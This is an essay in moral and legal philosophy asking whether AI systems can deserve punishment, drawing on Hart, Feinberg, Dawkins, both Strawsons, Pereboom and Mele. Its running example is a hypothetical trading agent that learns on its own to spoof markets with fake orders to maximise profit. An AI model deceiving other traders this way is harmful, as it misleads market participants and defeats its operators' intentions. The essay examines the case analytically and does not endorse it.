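# Whether a Machine Can Deserve Punishment, and Whether Punishment Needs Desert

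## Punishment, desert and control: what the terms mean

When a robot or an AI system causes harm, people may want to punish it. Scholars of ethics and the philosophy of law disagree widely about whether that makes sense. The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy argued in 2010 that criminal liability can attach to any entity, human, corporate or artificial, that meets all the requirements of an offence. Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, note that a sceptic may think punishing AI is as confused as hitting a computer when it crashes. According to Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, most theorists find the idea "utterly ludicrous", though he argues that it is not absurd.

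Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *‘Hard AI Crime’*, describe a case in which a firm sets an AI agent to trade on a financial market with the sole goal of making as much profit as it can. The agent learns from market data and its own earlier trades, and no person approves its orders. It eventually learns to spoof, which means placing large orders that it will cancel before anyone can fill them. Other traders mistake the orders for real demand, prices move, and the agent profits. Nobody at the firm intended this or could reasonably have foreseen it. In the "flash crash" of 2010, by contrast, the authorities traced a spoofing program to Navinder Sarao, a trader who had chosen the strategy himself.

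We can ask whether the agent deserves a penalty and whether a penalty would help. Desert depends on what the agent did and what kind of thing it is. A penalty would help if it led this agent or others like it to manipulate markets less often.

### What counts as punishment

Philosophers usually begin with the definition by H. L. A. Hart, the Oxford philosopher of law, which builds on earlier work by Antony Flew. *What is punishment?* (Thomsen, 2022) quotes the definition's five elements. Punishment must involve pain or other consequences normally considered unpleasant. It must be for an offence against legal rules, and it must fall on an actual or supposed offender for that offence. Human beings other than the offender must administer it intentionally. The authority imposing it must belong to the legal system whose rules the offence was against. Hart offered this definition only as the "standard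 or central case", which leaves room for punishment by parents and schools.

In 1965 the American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that the list leaves out condemnation. An authority deliberately issues a parking ticket when a driver breaks a rule, and the ticket costs the driver money, but it need not express moral condemnation. Feinberg called such things penalties and kept the word "punishment" for treatment that also expresses society's disapproval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001) follows him and adds that the burden must be intended. Taxes are also burdensome, but governments levy them to raise revenue, and the burden is a side effect.

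Hart's elements and Feinberg's addition, widened from crimes to wrongs in general, give a usable definition. Punishment is a hardship that someone with authority deliberately imposes on an agent for a wrong they judge the agent to have done, in a way that expresses condemnation. This definition will not fit every use of the word. Thomsen doubts that any definition could, and recommends being precise about which sense is meant.

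The phrase "a wrong they hold it to have done" allows for mistakes, so a court can punish an innocent person. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* cites Susan Dimock's contrary view that the penal system can victimise the innocent but cannot punish them. The choice of definition matters for machines. If guilt were part of the meaning of "punishment", nobody could ask whether it is right to punish a blameless machine, because the phrase would contradict itself. Hart called ruling out the question by definition a "definitional stop", and pointed out that the moral problem remains under another name.

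"Hardship" is harder to define. Hart's test was whether people normally find the treatment unpleasant, and Thomsen offers a counterexample. A vegan tourist commits a minor offence in a farming society, and the court sentences her to join the harvest festival, where everyone kills, cooks and eats animals. The locals love the festival, but she finds it horrible. Her sentence looks like a punishment, though Hart's wording excludes it. Requiring actual suffering instead would exclude other cases that seem to be punishment. Suppose a state sentences an offender to death, never tells her, and kills her under sedation while she sleeps. She suffers nothing, but most people would still say that the state punished her, presumably because she lost the rest of her life. So a hardship may be either a pain or a loss. Philosophers dispute whether a machine can undergo either.

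The words "on purpose" apply to the hardship itself. In another of Thomsen's cases, a rowdy crowd ignores warning signs, breaks into an abandoned laboratory and catches a dangerous infection. The government locks them all in a disused prison until the danger has passed. They did wrong, an authority confines them because of it, and prison is hard on them. But this is quarantine rather than punishment, because the government wants to protect other people and the crowd's suffering does not help it do that.

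### Five things to do to the trading agent

Suppose the firm and the market regulator discover the spoofing. They have several options, and the definition sorts them fairly well.

The firm's engineers could repair the agent by finding and rewriting whatever in its trading policy leads to the spoofing. They would be correcting a fault, as they would a rounding error. Repair follows a harm, as punishment does, but the two have almost nothing else in common. Repair isn't meant to impose hardship, it doesn't express condemnation, and it doesn't require anyone to think that the agent did wrong.

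A shutdown is closer to punishment, particularly if the regulator orders it, because a public authority is then responding to a breach of market rules. But if the only aim is to stop the losses, it is the same kind of case as the quarantine. The shutdown prevents the act by removing the ability to do it, which writers on punishment call incapacitation. It doesn't condemn the agent, and any loss to the agent is a side effect.

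The engineers could also retrain the agent with a training penalty, a negative score that adjusts a learning system so that it repeats the penalised behaviour less often. Behavioural psychologists would call this punishment, since they use the word for any consequence that makes a behaviour rarer. But it does not meet the definition above. The penalty need not respond to a wrong, since the same kind of score steers the agent away from trades that merely lose money. The engineers express no condemnation. The score also need not be a hardship for the agent, because it works by entering the calculation that updates the system. Even a much more elaborate penalty might not hurt the machine. Cogley imagines a military robot with "machine guilt", a state that would register a wrong act and its seriousness and then revise the robot's later choices, and he sees no reason why that state would have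 to feel unpleasant.

When the regulator fines the agent's trading account, it has authority and acts deliberately in response to a breach, but it may not be condemning the agent. According to *The Expressive Theory*, a set of course notes from Pomona College, Feinberg assumed that fines are not punishments, and used this to explain why the law tolerates strict liability (liability without any proof of fault) where the sanction is a fine but not where it is prison. That assumption is too sweeping. Students in the course raised the example of the fine for parking in a space for disabled people, which comes with plenty of resentment. So a fine on the agent could be a condemnation if the regulator meant it as one. The bigger obstacle to calling the fine a punishment of the agent is that the money belongs to the firm. The fine may change what the agent does, since it lowers the profit that the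 agent maximises, but the loss falls on the firm's owners, who are innocent in this case. Abbott and Sarch call this the spillover problem, and it also arises with corporate fines, which fall on shareholders.

Last, a court could hold a hearing, find publicly that the agent manipulated the market, and order its deletion as the sentence. This case has authority, purpose, a wrong that the court holds the agent to have done, and condemnation in the verdict. Only the hardship is in doubt. Abbott and Sarch offer a reply for anyone who wants to call this punishment. Hart asked for consequences "normally considered unpleasant", and termination is normally considered unpleasant, whatever a particular defendant feels. They also suggest, as perhaps the stronger answer, that conviction and punishment are separable, so a court might intelligibly convict an AI of an offence even if nothing it did to the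 AI afterwards could count as punishment.

### Desert

None of this settles whether the agent deserves anything. Desert is what it is fitting for an agent to receive because of what it did or is, whether or not any good comes of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* analyses a typical desert claim into a deserver, something deserved, and a ground (the "desert base") that links the two. In Feinberg's examples, an athlete deserves a prize for excelling in a competition, a researcher deserves gratitude for perfecting a serum, and a criminal deserves his community's contempt for his crimes. The deserver need not be a person, since people naturally say that a beautiful old city deserves preservation. "The trading agent deserves deletion" therefore makes sense as a claim, but it is an open question whether any ground makes it true.

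Causing harm is not enough to deserve punishment. A cracked pipe that floods a kitchen causes the damage but is not to blame for it. The exchange's records show that the agent's orders moved the price, but calling the agent blameworthy adds the claim that it is a fitting target of moral blame for what it did.

Legal liability is different again, because it depends on what rules a society happens to have. In an example from the *Desert* entry, a grandfather leaves his whole fortune to a rich and vicious grandson who never treated him with respect, and nothing to a poor grandchild who was always kind. The grandson is legally entitled to the money but does not deserve it. The law can also impose burdens that people do not deserve. Product liability, for example, can make a manufacturer pay for a defect that no amount of care would have caught. Nerantzi and Sartor observe that civil law readily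 accommodates this kind of liability, while criminal law resists it. A legislature could pass a statute that made the agent's account liable for manipulation, but that would not settle whether the agent deserved punishment.

Usefulness is the easiest of these to confuse with desert, because people often cite both in defending a sanction. If punishing an innocent man would end a riot, that is a fact about him, but hardly anyone would accept that he deserves punishment because of it. Some philosophers explain this by the general principle that people can deserve things only on grounds for which they are responsible. That principle is too strong as it stands, since restaurant customers who fall ill from spoiled food deserve compensation even though they are not responsible for falling ill. It is much more plausible for punishment and blame, and the dispute over machines is largely about what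 this sort of responsibility requires.

A claim of desert can itself rest on benefits. A footballer who handles the ball deserves to concede a free kick, but only because the game has a rule to that effect, and it has the rule because the game goes better that way. The philosopher Derk Pereboom uses "basic desert" for desert that has no such backing and rests only on having knowingly done wrong. (Feinberg used "basic" differently. For him, the basic things people deserve are attitudes such as approval and disapproval, which prizes and penalties express.) Suppose that the trading firm has closed, that the agent will never run again, and that no person or machine will ever learn what became of it. Deleting the agent now would deter and protect nobody, so if it still deserves deletion, it deserves it in the basic sense.

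### Two kinds of justification, and two kinds of control

Theories of why punishment is justified fall into two main families. Retributivism, which is backward-looking, holds that punishment is justified because, and only to the extent that, the wrongdoer deserves it. On this view, a court that wants to punish the trading agent must first establish that the agent can deserve punishment, and then that it did something to deserve it. If the court fails to establish either, the good that the punishment might do cannot justify it.

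A control-based justification of punishment appeals to its effect on future behaviour. Punishment may deter the offender or others by making them expect a penalty for the act. It may also incapacitate the offender, as a prison sentence does, or reform them. Jeremy Bentham, the classic defender of this approach, held that all punishment is in itself an evil, justified only if it prevents a greater one. Whether punishment is justified therefore depends on its actual effects. According to *Legal Punishment*, the benefits must outweigh the harms and expense, including those that fall on families and taxpayers, and no less burdensome method may achieve the same result.

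Many theories mix the two. Hart thought it a mistake to expect one answer, because there are several questions: why have an institution of punishment at all, whom may it punish, and how severely? He gave a forward-looking answer to the first, that the institution exists to prevent crime, but he held that fairness limits who may be punished, even when punishing other people would be useful.

The word "control" has different meanings on the two sides of this debate. In a control-based justification of punishment, it means the control that other people gain over an agent by punishing it. Bentham could regard criminal law as a method of controlling human conduct in this sense. When philosophers say that blame requires control, they mean self-control, the agent's power to guide what it does. A handler may have excellent control over a dog that has very little self-control. The two kinds of control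 are sometimes connected. Course notes from Pomona College on Hart's theory of excuses mention people who understand what will happen to them and still cannot control their behaviour. Threats cannot deter such people, so their lack of self-control also limits the control that anyone can gain by threatening them. But if a regulator finds that it can reliably steer a trading agent with penalties, it has evidence of its own control over the agent and has not yet shown that the agent has the kind of self-control that blame requires.

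### A ladder of cases

We can ask three questions about anything that may have caused harm, whatever kind of thing it is. Did it cause the harm? Can people influence its later behaviour by how they respond to it? Is it a fitting target of blame?

| Case | Caused the harm? | Open to influence? | Open to blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car that stalls in fast traffic and causes a collision | Yes | No | No |
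| A dog that bites a visitor | Yes | Yes | No |
| A small child who carries drugs for an adult | Yes, in part | Yes | Hardly |
| The trading agent | Yes | Yes, if it goes on learning | Disputed |
| A sane adult who spoofs the market | Yes | Usually | Yes, on the ordinary view |

A mechanic can change what a car does, but only by repairing it. The car can't learn from or anticipate being shouted at, or being thrashed by its driver, as in an example from the biologist Richard Dawkins.

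The dog does learn, which is why owners train dogs. People have sometimes gone further and treated animals as culprits. Cogley mentions medieval courts that executed pigs for murder and one that sentenced a rooster to death for laying an egg. The modern view is that the pigs weren't guilty of anything, even though they did the killing.

Abbott and Sarch give the example of an adult who uses a five-year-old as a drug courier. The law would generally hold the adult criminally liable but not the child, even though the child acts intentionally. Nerantzi and Sartor point out that even infants can act intentionally while lacking the capacity to understand moral reasons and act on them. Parents still scold small children, and it often works.

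Nerantzi and Sartor place the trading agent in much the same position. They think such agents can be "deterred but not blamed", because they respond only to what affects their own goal. Cogley thinks engineers could one day build robots that respond to moral considerations within their field of operation, and that such robots could be blameworthy.

The adult trader knows that spoofing is wrong, could have refrained, and has good reason to fear prosecution, so most people would answer yes to all three questions. Philosophers disagree about the last question even in this case. Pereboom denies that anyone is ever blameworthy in the sense that involves basic desert.

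## Whether a machine whose behaviour is fixed by its program can be blamed

Most people would blame a human trader who spoofs the market but would hesitate to blame a trading agent that does the same. The usual reason is that the agent only does what its program makes it do. An article in Fast Company applies this reasoning to a self-driving taxi that hits a pedestrian. The taxi's code and sensor data determine its behaviour, and it seems odd to morally judge a machine that had no choice.

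A program is deterministic if the same input and the same internal state always give the same output. Philosophers use "determinism" for the broader thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, including every human decision. If that thesis is true, the human trader's decision to spoof was as fixed as the agent's. Anyone who excuses the agent because its program fixed its decision would then have to explain why the trader shouldn't be excused too.

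### Dawkins's argument, forwards and backwards

Richard Dawkins thinks that it does cover the trader. Dawkins (2006), in *Let's all stop beating Basil's car*, recalls Basil Fawlty, the hotelier in a British television comedy, whose car won't start. Basil warns the car, counts to three, gives it one more chance and then thrashes it with a branch. We laugh at him, and Dawkins asks why we don't laugh at a judge who punishes a murderer. His argument comes to this:

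1. When a computer malfunctions, we don't punish it. We find the fault and repair it.
2. The laws of physics govern human brains as surely as they govern computers.
3. If physical causes produced a thing's bad behaviour, retribution against it makes no sense.
4. So retribution against a murderer makes no more sense than thrashing a car.

Dawkins concludes that court hearings about diminished responsibility are as pointless for a man as for a car, and that we should regard even child murderers as faulty units that need fixing or replacing. He suspects that natural selection built blame into our brains as part of a "useful fiction", a short cut for dealing with a world too complicated to analyse properly. He objects only to retribution, so a state that followed his advice could still lock up murderers to protect other people.

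The weak point is premise 3, which Dawkins puts forward as a rhetorical question and doesn't defend. Perhaps we repair computers instead of punishing them because they are physical systems, or perhaps because the computers we are used to can't understand a reproach, care about anyone or see that they have done wrong. The second reason doesn't apply to an adult murderer, who can usually do all of these things even though their brain obeys physics throughout.

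Compatibilists, who hold that an agent can be morally responsible even if determinism is true, reject premise 3. Incompatibilists deny that the two are compatible. *On the way home* (Why Evolution Is True, 2017), a blogger's account of an interview with Dawkins, reports that Dawkins agreed that everything we do is fixed in advance, leaving aside any quantum events in our brains, but said he didn't really understand compatibilism.

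A compatibilist can run the argument in reverse:

1. Some people deserve blame for what they do.
2. The laws of physics govern human brains as surely as they govern computers.
3. So an agent can deserve blame even though physical causes produced its behaviour, and this holds for machines as well as people.

Both arguments compare brains to computers, but Dawkins reasons from his certainty that nobody should blame a computer to a conclusion about people, while the compatibilist starts with the certainty that some people deserve blame and reasons to machines. The comparison alone is no reason to prefer either direction. Cogley needs only a cautious version of the comparison for his argument about military robots. Some writers object that a robot's will could only be determined, never free. He replies that nobody has settled whether human wills are free in the relevant sense, so we shouldn't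 fault robots for missing a standard that we might miss too.

The reversed argument removes only the excuse that a machine followed its program. A calculator and an accountant may both obey physics, but the calculator is still blameless for a wrong sum because it doesn't understand anything. Following its program would not be enough to excuse the trading agent, but the agent may well have a better defence.

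### Galen Strawson's regress

Incompatibilists need to give a reason to accept something like premise 3. The philosopher Galen Strawson (1994) gives one, which he calls the Basic Argument, in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*. He argues that nobody is ultimately responsible for anything, whether or not determinism is true, which is a stronger claim than most incompatibilists want to make.

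The human trader spoofs because he wants money and doesn't much care about the people he deceives, so what he does depends on what he is like mentally. Strawson infers that to be truly responsible for the spoofing, the trader must be truly responsible for being like that, at least in certain respects. He must have consciously chosen his priorities and succeeded in giving them to himself, not just somehow caused himself to be greedy.

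But nobody can make a reasoned choice without already having preferences or values to choose by. If the trader is to be responsible for what he chose, he must also be responsible for the earlier values that guided his choice, which means that he chose those values in the light of still earlier ones. The same goes for those, and so on without end. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, so nobody is truly responsible for what they are or what they do.

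Strawson also gives a less formal version of the argument. People begin with a character from heredity and early experience, and nobody thinks a child is responsible for those. Strawson doesn't deny that people can change themselves later, but how they try to change, and how far they succeed, will depend on the character that heredity and experience have already given them.

The regress is very short for the trading agent. The agent seeks profit because the firm gave it that goal, and there was no earlier version of the agent that could have chosen a different one. The human trader's regress has more steps, but it also ends in something he didn't choose. If the argument works, then neither can be blamed, so it gives no special protection to machines.

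Strawson thinks it incontrovertible that people do what they do because of the way they are. He says an opponent has to dispute the next step, that to be responsible for what they do, people must be responsible for the way they are. Kant accepted this requirement and held that people do create their own character, but few philosophers would follow him now. The more common response is to reject the requirement. Hartman argues in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson’s Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* that our ordinary ideas about responsibility partly support the requirement and partly contradict it. If so, Strawson can't defend it simply by appealing to common sense.

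Strawson's argument rules out "true" responsibility, which he explains with the story of heaven and hell. It is the kind of responsibility that would make it at least intelligible to suppose that eternal torment could be a just punishment. Perhaps nobody could be responsible to that degree without having created themselves, but it doesn't follow that a trader must have created himself to deserve a public reprimand and a ban from the exchange. Strawson would answer that any punishment, however light, is ultimately unfair to someone who didn't make himself, but that answer again relies on the disputed demand.

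Suppose you are about to spend your last ten-pound note on a cake, and someone is standing on the steps of the shop with a charity collecting tin. Galen Strawson says it will seem completely up to you what you do next, even if you accept his Basic Argument. In an interview called *The Buck Stops -- Where?* he admitted that he can't really live with the argument's conclusion from day to day, though he considers it proved with complete certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* lists him with Pereboom, Spinoza, Nietzsche and others who reject responsibility in the sense that involves basic desert. Some of them think such responsibility is possible in principle, but that our best theories of the world give us strong reasons to doubt that anyone has it.

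### P. F. Strawson and the argument from excuses

In his 1962 lecture "Freedom and Resentment", Galen Strawson's father, P. F. Strawson, looked at how people treat each other rather than at what ultimate responsibility would require. He looked in particular at what leads people to stop blaming someone.

He began with what he called reactive attitudes, such as resentment, gratitude, indignation and hurt feelings, which are responses to the good or ill will that other people show us. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare use the example of a person who falls into you. If they were rushing to help you, your resentment will probably disappear, and you may even be grateful. If they were recklessly pushing past to see someone else, you will still resent it, though perhaps a little less than a deliberate shove. The bruise is the same each time, but you care about how much regard the person had for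 you.

Strawson contrasted reactive attitudes, such as resentment, with the objective attitude, in which we see a person as something to manage, treat or train. A psychiatrist may take the objective attitude to a delusional patient. She may be kind to him, fear him or pity him, but she doesn't argue with him as an equal or resent what he says.

According to Strawson, we withhold blame in two sorts of situation. In the first, the person acted by accident, under pressure or in ignorance, and so didn't show the ill will we thought we saw. We still treat them as a responsible adult, but don't blame them for this act. In the second, something is wrong with the person's ability to take part in ordinary relationships. The Open University's course material on Strawson divides these people into those who are temporarily not themselves and those who are not fully responsible because of who or how they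 are, such as children and addicts. Strawson thought the objective attitude appropriate towards the second group.

Determinism supplies neither sort of excuse. Even if it is true, people sometimes act on purpose and with full knowledge of what they are doing, and some of them act out of malice. It also couldn't show that everyone is immature or deranged, since those words describe people who differ from the norm. Pamela Hieronymi, whose book *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* reconstructs Strawson's lecture, takes this to be its central argument: no thesis that is true of everyone could give us a reason to abandon the reactive attitudes. Other readers take Strawson to mean that we are psychologically incapable of giving up resentment altogether. That would be a weaker defence of blame, because we may be stuck with attitudes that aren't justified.

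R. Jay Wallace developed the argument in the 1990s. On his account, an excuse shows that the person didn't violate a moral demand, because he never made the choice his behaviour suggested. An exemption shows that he lacked the general power to grasp moral reasons and govern his conduct by them. Wallace pointed out that a person whose behaviour has causes can still make choices and have that power, so determinism neither excuses nor exempts him.

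An incompatibilist can reply that all these excuses ultimately hold because the person could not have done otherwise. If that is why we excuse people, determinism would excuse everyone. But this explanation doesn't fit ordinary cases very well. Someone who steps on your hand without seeing it could easily have put his foot somewhere else. We excuse him because he didn't know your hand was there, without first asking whether his step was inevitable.

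If Strawson and Wallace are right, whether we can blame the trading agent depends on whether it knew what it was doing, whether the spoofing showed disregard for other traders, and whether it can understand a moral demand at all, not on whether it is deterministic. An agent that responds only to profit seems exempt from blame for the same reason a small child is. Gogoshin, in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, observes that philosophers who follow Strawson typically leave robots out of the moral community, but Strawson's approach doesn't require excluding every possible machine. Engineers now take the objective attitude to the agent, studying and adjusting it, but this doesn't prove that no other attitude could be fitting. Strawson noted that we can take the objective attitude to normal adults too, for instance when we are tired of arguing with them.

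### Whether randomness would help

If machines can't be blamed because their programs are fixed, we could try to make the programs less fixed. Language models are a simple case in which to see what that would achieve. A language model produces text one word (or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every candidate and selects one. Engineers can have it always select the most likely word, so that the same prompt gives the same text, or have it draw a word at random according to the probabilities.

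Suppose two firms use copies of the same language model to write their trading orders. At one point the model gives a probability of 0.6 to the word that begins a fake order and 0.4 to the word that begins an honest one. The first firm's copy always picks the most likely word, so it places the fake order in every rerun of the situation. The second firm's copy picks at random according to those probabilities, so it places the fake order in about six runs out of ten and the honest one in the rest. In one clear sense, the second copy could have done otherwise.

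It would be strange to call the random copy more blameworthy than the other when it spoofs. The two copies have the same scores and the same values and knowledge, if they have any. When the random copy spoofs in one run and trades honestly in the next, the runs differ only in a number from a random number generator, which the model had no influence over. If anything, the draw weakens the case for blame, because what the model does then depends partly on chance and not only on its assessment of the options.

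The random copy can be the more harmful one. If the probabilities were reversed, the copy that takes the most likely word would never spoof, while the random copy would spoof in four runs out of ten.

The amount of chance in a model's choice of words depends on a setting called temperature. If a word has score *z* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is proportional to exp(*z*/*T*). If the fake order has a probability of 0.6 at a temperature of 1, its probability is about 0.55 at a temperature of 2 and about 0.98 at 0.1. As the temperature approaches zero, the model approaches the copy that always takes the most likely word. An incompatibilist who thinks that chance makes blame possible would have to say that it becomes possible as soon as an engineer sets the temperature above zero.

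Most computers use a pseudo-random generator, which calculates random-looking numbers from a starting value called a seed. With the same seed and the same prompt, the "random" copy will write the same order again, so it too is deterministic. If the firm replaced the generator with a device that measures radioactive decay, then, on the standard reading of quantum physics, nothing would fix the outcome in advance. But it is hard to believe that installing this device would make the agent blameworthy.

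The same reasoning applies to people. Galen Strawson calls it absurd to suppose that random factors, for which nobody is responsible, could help to make someone responsible for what they are. Some incompatibilists think chance can help if it occurs at the right point. In Robert Kane's example, a person torn between two courses of action is trying to follow both. Chance decides which effort succeeds, but either way she has done something she was trying to do for her own reasons. The language model is arguably similar in that both words came from its own scores, but drawing a word from a list of probabilities involves nothing like the effort that Kane relies on for each option. So if a machine could ever meet Kane's conditions, it would be because of what happened before the draw.

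### Values that someone else put there

A better objection to blaming machines is that people deliberately made the agent and gave it its goal, which nobody did to the trader, even though both may be determined.

Philosophers have studied this kind of situation for decades with stories about manipulated people. The best known are Pereboom's four cases about a man called Plum, who kills a man called White for selfish reasons. Plum always satisfies the usual compatibilist conditions. He can generally regulate his behaviour by moral reasons, he endorses the desire that he acts on, and the desire isn't irresistible. The cases differ in how he came to reason as he does:

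1. Neuroscientists manipulate Plum's brain when he is an adult, so that he reasons selfishly and decides to kill White.
2. Neuroscientists program Plum at the beginning of his life, so that he will often reason selfishly and will eventually make the same decision.
3. Plum's family and community train him so rigorously as a child, when he is too young to resist, that he later makes the same decision.
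4. Plum has an ordinary upbringing in a deterministic world, and his genes and circumstances lead him to make the same decision.

Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum is not responsible in Case 1. He then argues that each case is relevantly like the next. His reason for treating the first two alike, quoted in Gudmunsen's doctoral thesis *Artificial Moral Agency* (2023), is that it seems irrelevant whether the programming happened a few seconds or forty years before the killing. If no step makes a difference, Plum isn't responsible in Case 4 either, and Case 4 is our own situation if determinism is true. Pereboom's explanation is that in every case factors beyond Plum's control determine what he does.

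This directly answers the argument from excuses. Plum shows ill will and has the capacities Wallace requires, yet most people are reluctant to blame him in Case 1.

Greene and Cohen (2004), in *For the law, neuroscience changes nothing and everything*, use a similar story for a different purpose. Scientists create a man they call Mr Puppet, choosing his genes and scripting the important events of his life so that he will become a criminal. He commits a murder, as they planned. He is rational and knows what he is doing, so current law would convict him. Greene and Cohen expect readers to feel that he isn't really to blame. They argue that everyone, like Mr Puppet, is formed by causes beyond their control, and conclude that people are incompatibilists without fully realising it.

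Course notes on the paper, Pomona College's *Greene and Cohen's incompatibilism*, call Mr Puppet the critical part of the argument, because Greene and Cohen have no other way of showing that people are implicit incompatibilists. But a reader may excuse Mr Puppet because someone used him, or may be so angry with the scientists that he seems a minor figure. A reader who reacts in either way could still consistently blame murderers whom nobody designed.

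Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä apply the manipulation cases to robots. They noticed that when philosophers argue that robots can't be responsible because they lack some capacity, engineers reply that the next generation will have it. So in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), they imagine a robot that has all the capacities in question. It is conscious, has emotions, understands the consequences of its actions and can reflect critically on its values. They argue that it would still not be responsible, because of how it came to have these features. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), they defend the same conclusion and add that a robot that can't be a moral agent can't be partly responsible either.

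They rely on a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who loves her work and does it for twelve hours a day. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but values many other things more, for reasons she has refined over many years. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. When persuasion fails, he hires brainwashers who secretly replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it, and approves of her new life when she reflects on it. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous, meaning that she governs herself by values that are her own, and that Beth isn't. Since the two women are now alike in every relevant psychological respect, the difference must lie in their histories.

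Mele's explanation is that a person is compelled to have a value when the value is "unsheddable" and she didn't arrange for it to be so. An unsheddable value is one she can't get rid of, or even put herself in a position to get rid of. Beth had values of her own that the brainwashers bypassed, but Mele extends the idea to an agent that a devil creates with unsheddable values already in place.

Hakli and Mäkelä think that robots are in the position of the devil's creature, even though modern robots learn, often in ways that surprise their designers. A machine with no goal would do nothing, not even learn, so its designers have to give it some objective, such as a reward function, which scores its behaviour during learning. It learns everything in pursuit of that objective, which it can't shed. By contrast, they imagine a soldier's son who takes on his father's values and becomes a mercenary,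 then grows uneasy, rejects nearly everything he used to believe and becomes a peace activist.

The trading agent illustrates this argument well. The firm gave it the goal of profit, and it learned to spoof because spoofing was profitable, not because an engineer taught it to. It can't evaluate whether profit is worth pursuing. If Hakli and Mäkelä are right, it wouldn't be responsible for spoofing even if the firm had given it every mental capacity that the trader has.

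### Two replies to the manipulation cases

Michael McKenna sorted compatibilist replies to manipulation arguments into "hard-line" and "soft-line". Hard-liners accept that the manipulated person is responsible, while soft-liners deny this and point to some difference between manipulation and an ordinary life.

McKenna defended the hard line against Pereboom by taking the four cases in reverse order. In Case 4, Plum is an ordinary man in a deterministic world, and whether such people are responsible is the point in dispute. Someone still undecided about that should not assume that Plum is blameless. If the cases really are alike, the question should also stay open in Cases 3, 2 and 1. Perhaps Plum is responsible in all four, and the neuroscientists distract us from seeing it.

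Other hard-liners give more general reasons. Harry Frankfurt held that the sort of people we are counts, rather than how we became that way. Circumstances beyond our control shape all of us, and he saw no difference in this respect between natural forces and the designs of other people. Gary Watson also found it hard to see how any difference between natural and purposeful determination could matter to freedom.

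An example in Mele's *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* supports them up to a point. Carl has promised himself not to eat snacks for six months, but he often has a resistible urge to snack and sometimes gives in. Suppose that a manipulator uses subliminal messages to cause one extra urge a day, and that Carl gives in to about 5 per cent of these. It isn't plausible that Carl's responsibility depends on whether a particular urge came from the messages or arose normally, so a manipulator's involvement is not enough to excuse someone. But Carl keeps his old values and can resist, so he is in a much better position than Beth. Hard-liners have to say that even Beth is responsible for how she lives after the brainwashing, a claim that McKenna himself calls "jarring".

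Soft-liners avoid saying this, but they have to find the relevant difference. Mele and John Martin Fischer think it depends on what the manipulators bypass. Beth had her own values and ways of reasoning, and the brainwashers overrode them. Fischer says the same of Plum in Case 1, because the process that leads him to kill isn't his own. In Case 2, however, the neuroscientists were there from the start, so there was no earlier Plum to override. Fischer therefore thinks that the way of reasoning they gave Plum is his own, and that he can be responsible. If this is right, the step from Case 1 to Case 2 in Pereboom's series fails, not because of the time that passes before the killing, but because Plum already had values to replace only in Case 1.

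This is awkward for Hakli and Mäkelä, because building a robot is much more like programming Plum at birth than like brainwashing Beth. In another of Mele's stories, the goddess Diana assembles a human embryo so that the man it becomes, Ernie, will perform a certain act thirty years later. Mele suggests that compatibilists should accept Ernie as free and responsible. Hakli and Mäkelä anticipate the reply that genes and upbringing determine people too, and they answer that the kind of determination matters, not determination itself. In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen points out that this doesn't meet the challenge. Fischer and Frankfurt, as compatibilists, already accept that determination itself doesn't rule out responsibility. They want to know why being designed is a greater threat to responsibility than being born, and Hakli and Mäkelä haven't explained why.

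Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias have tried to distinguish Diana from ordinary parents by identifying the "causal source" of an action, meaning whatever has the strongest and most reliable causal connection with it across different circumstances. Your decision to go home is normally the causal source of your going home, because you would have stayed if you had decided to stay. Diana is the causal source of what Ernie does, because she would have built him differently if necessary to get the same result. Ordinary parents have no comparable control over their child's later actions.

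Hannah Tierney and David Glick challenge Deery and Nahmias's account with the case of a distracted driver who crashes at a pothole. On that account, the pothole might turn out to be the causal source of the crash, yet the driver is surely to blame. Gudmunsen therefore proposes that a causal source takes away responsibility only if it is another agent's action. This implies that if a freak electrical field rather than a dean had given Beth her new values, her history would no longer excuse her. Gudmunsen accepts this, but many people won't, because she would have lost her old values just as suddenly and with just as little say in the matter.

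Whether the trading agent has an excuse depends on the details of these accounts. Robyn Repko Waller holds that manipulation reduces blame when another agent effectively intends the action and brings it about. Nobody at the firm intended the spoofing, so Waller's condition gives the trading agent no excuse. Gudmunsen does not require intention, because an accidental manipulator seems to deprive people of self-control as much as a deliberate one. He concludes that the designers' actions remain the causal source of what today's machines do, including those that learn. It is doubtful that this is true of the spoofing. The firm's choice of goal strongly influenced the general direction of the agent's trading, since a different goal would have produced different trades. But with the same goal and different market data, the agent might never have discovered spoofing, and engineers who hadn't foreseen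 it would not have changed the design to bring it about.

In *Designing responsible agents*, Gudmunsen (2025) argues that designed agents can be responsible under all the mainstream theories of responsibility. How hard it would be to build one depends on which reply to the design cases is correct. Hard-liners would require only that the machine have the right capacities. Some soft-liners would also require its engineers to give up a good deal of their influence over how it turns out.

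### Programming or upbringing?

If upbringing leaves a person responsible and programming doesn't, it matters whether training is more like upbringing or programming. In traditional programming, engineers write down what the machine is to do. In training, they choose a goal, data and a learning procedure, which then makes a very large number of small adjustments that nobody decides on individually. Cogley describes how a system that learns chess this way becomes sensitive to considerations such as material advantage and king safety. Its knowledge isn't stored as written rules, and he thinks much human moral judgement works similarly, as when we recoil from cruelty to a puppy without deliberating. In these respects training is more like bringing up a child. It works through examples and correction, and the results can surprise everyone involved.

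But parents have much less power than engineers. A child is born with desires of its own and meets friends, teachers and books that its parents didn't select. Engineers can choose everything the machine learns from, and if they dislike the result they can go back to an earlier version and try again. A closer human comparison might be a cult that controls everything its children see and hear. In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen says that people indoctrinated like this from birth will probably lack autonomy in many of their actions, while those with an ordinary upbringing have enough of it to be responsible in general.

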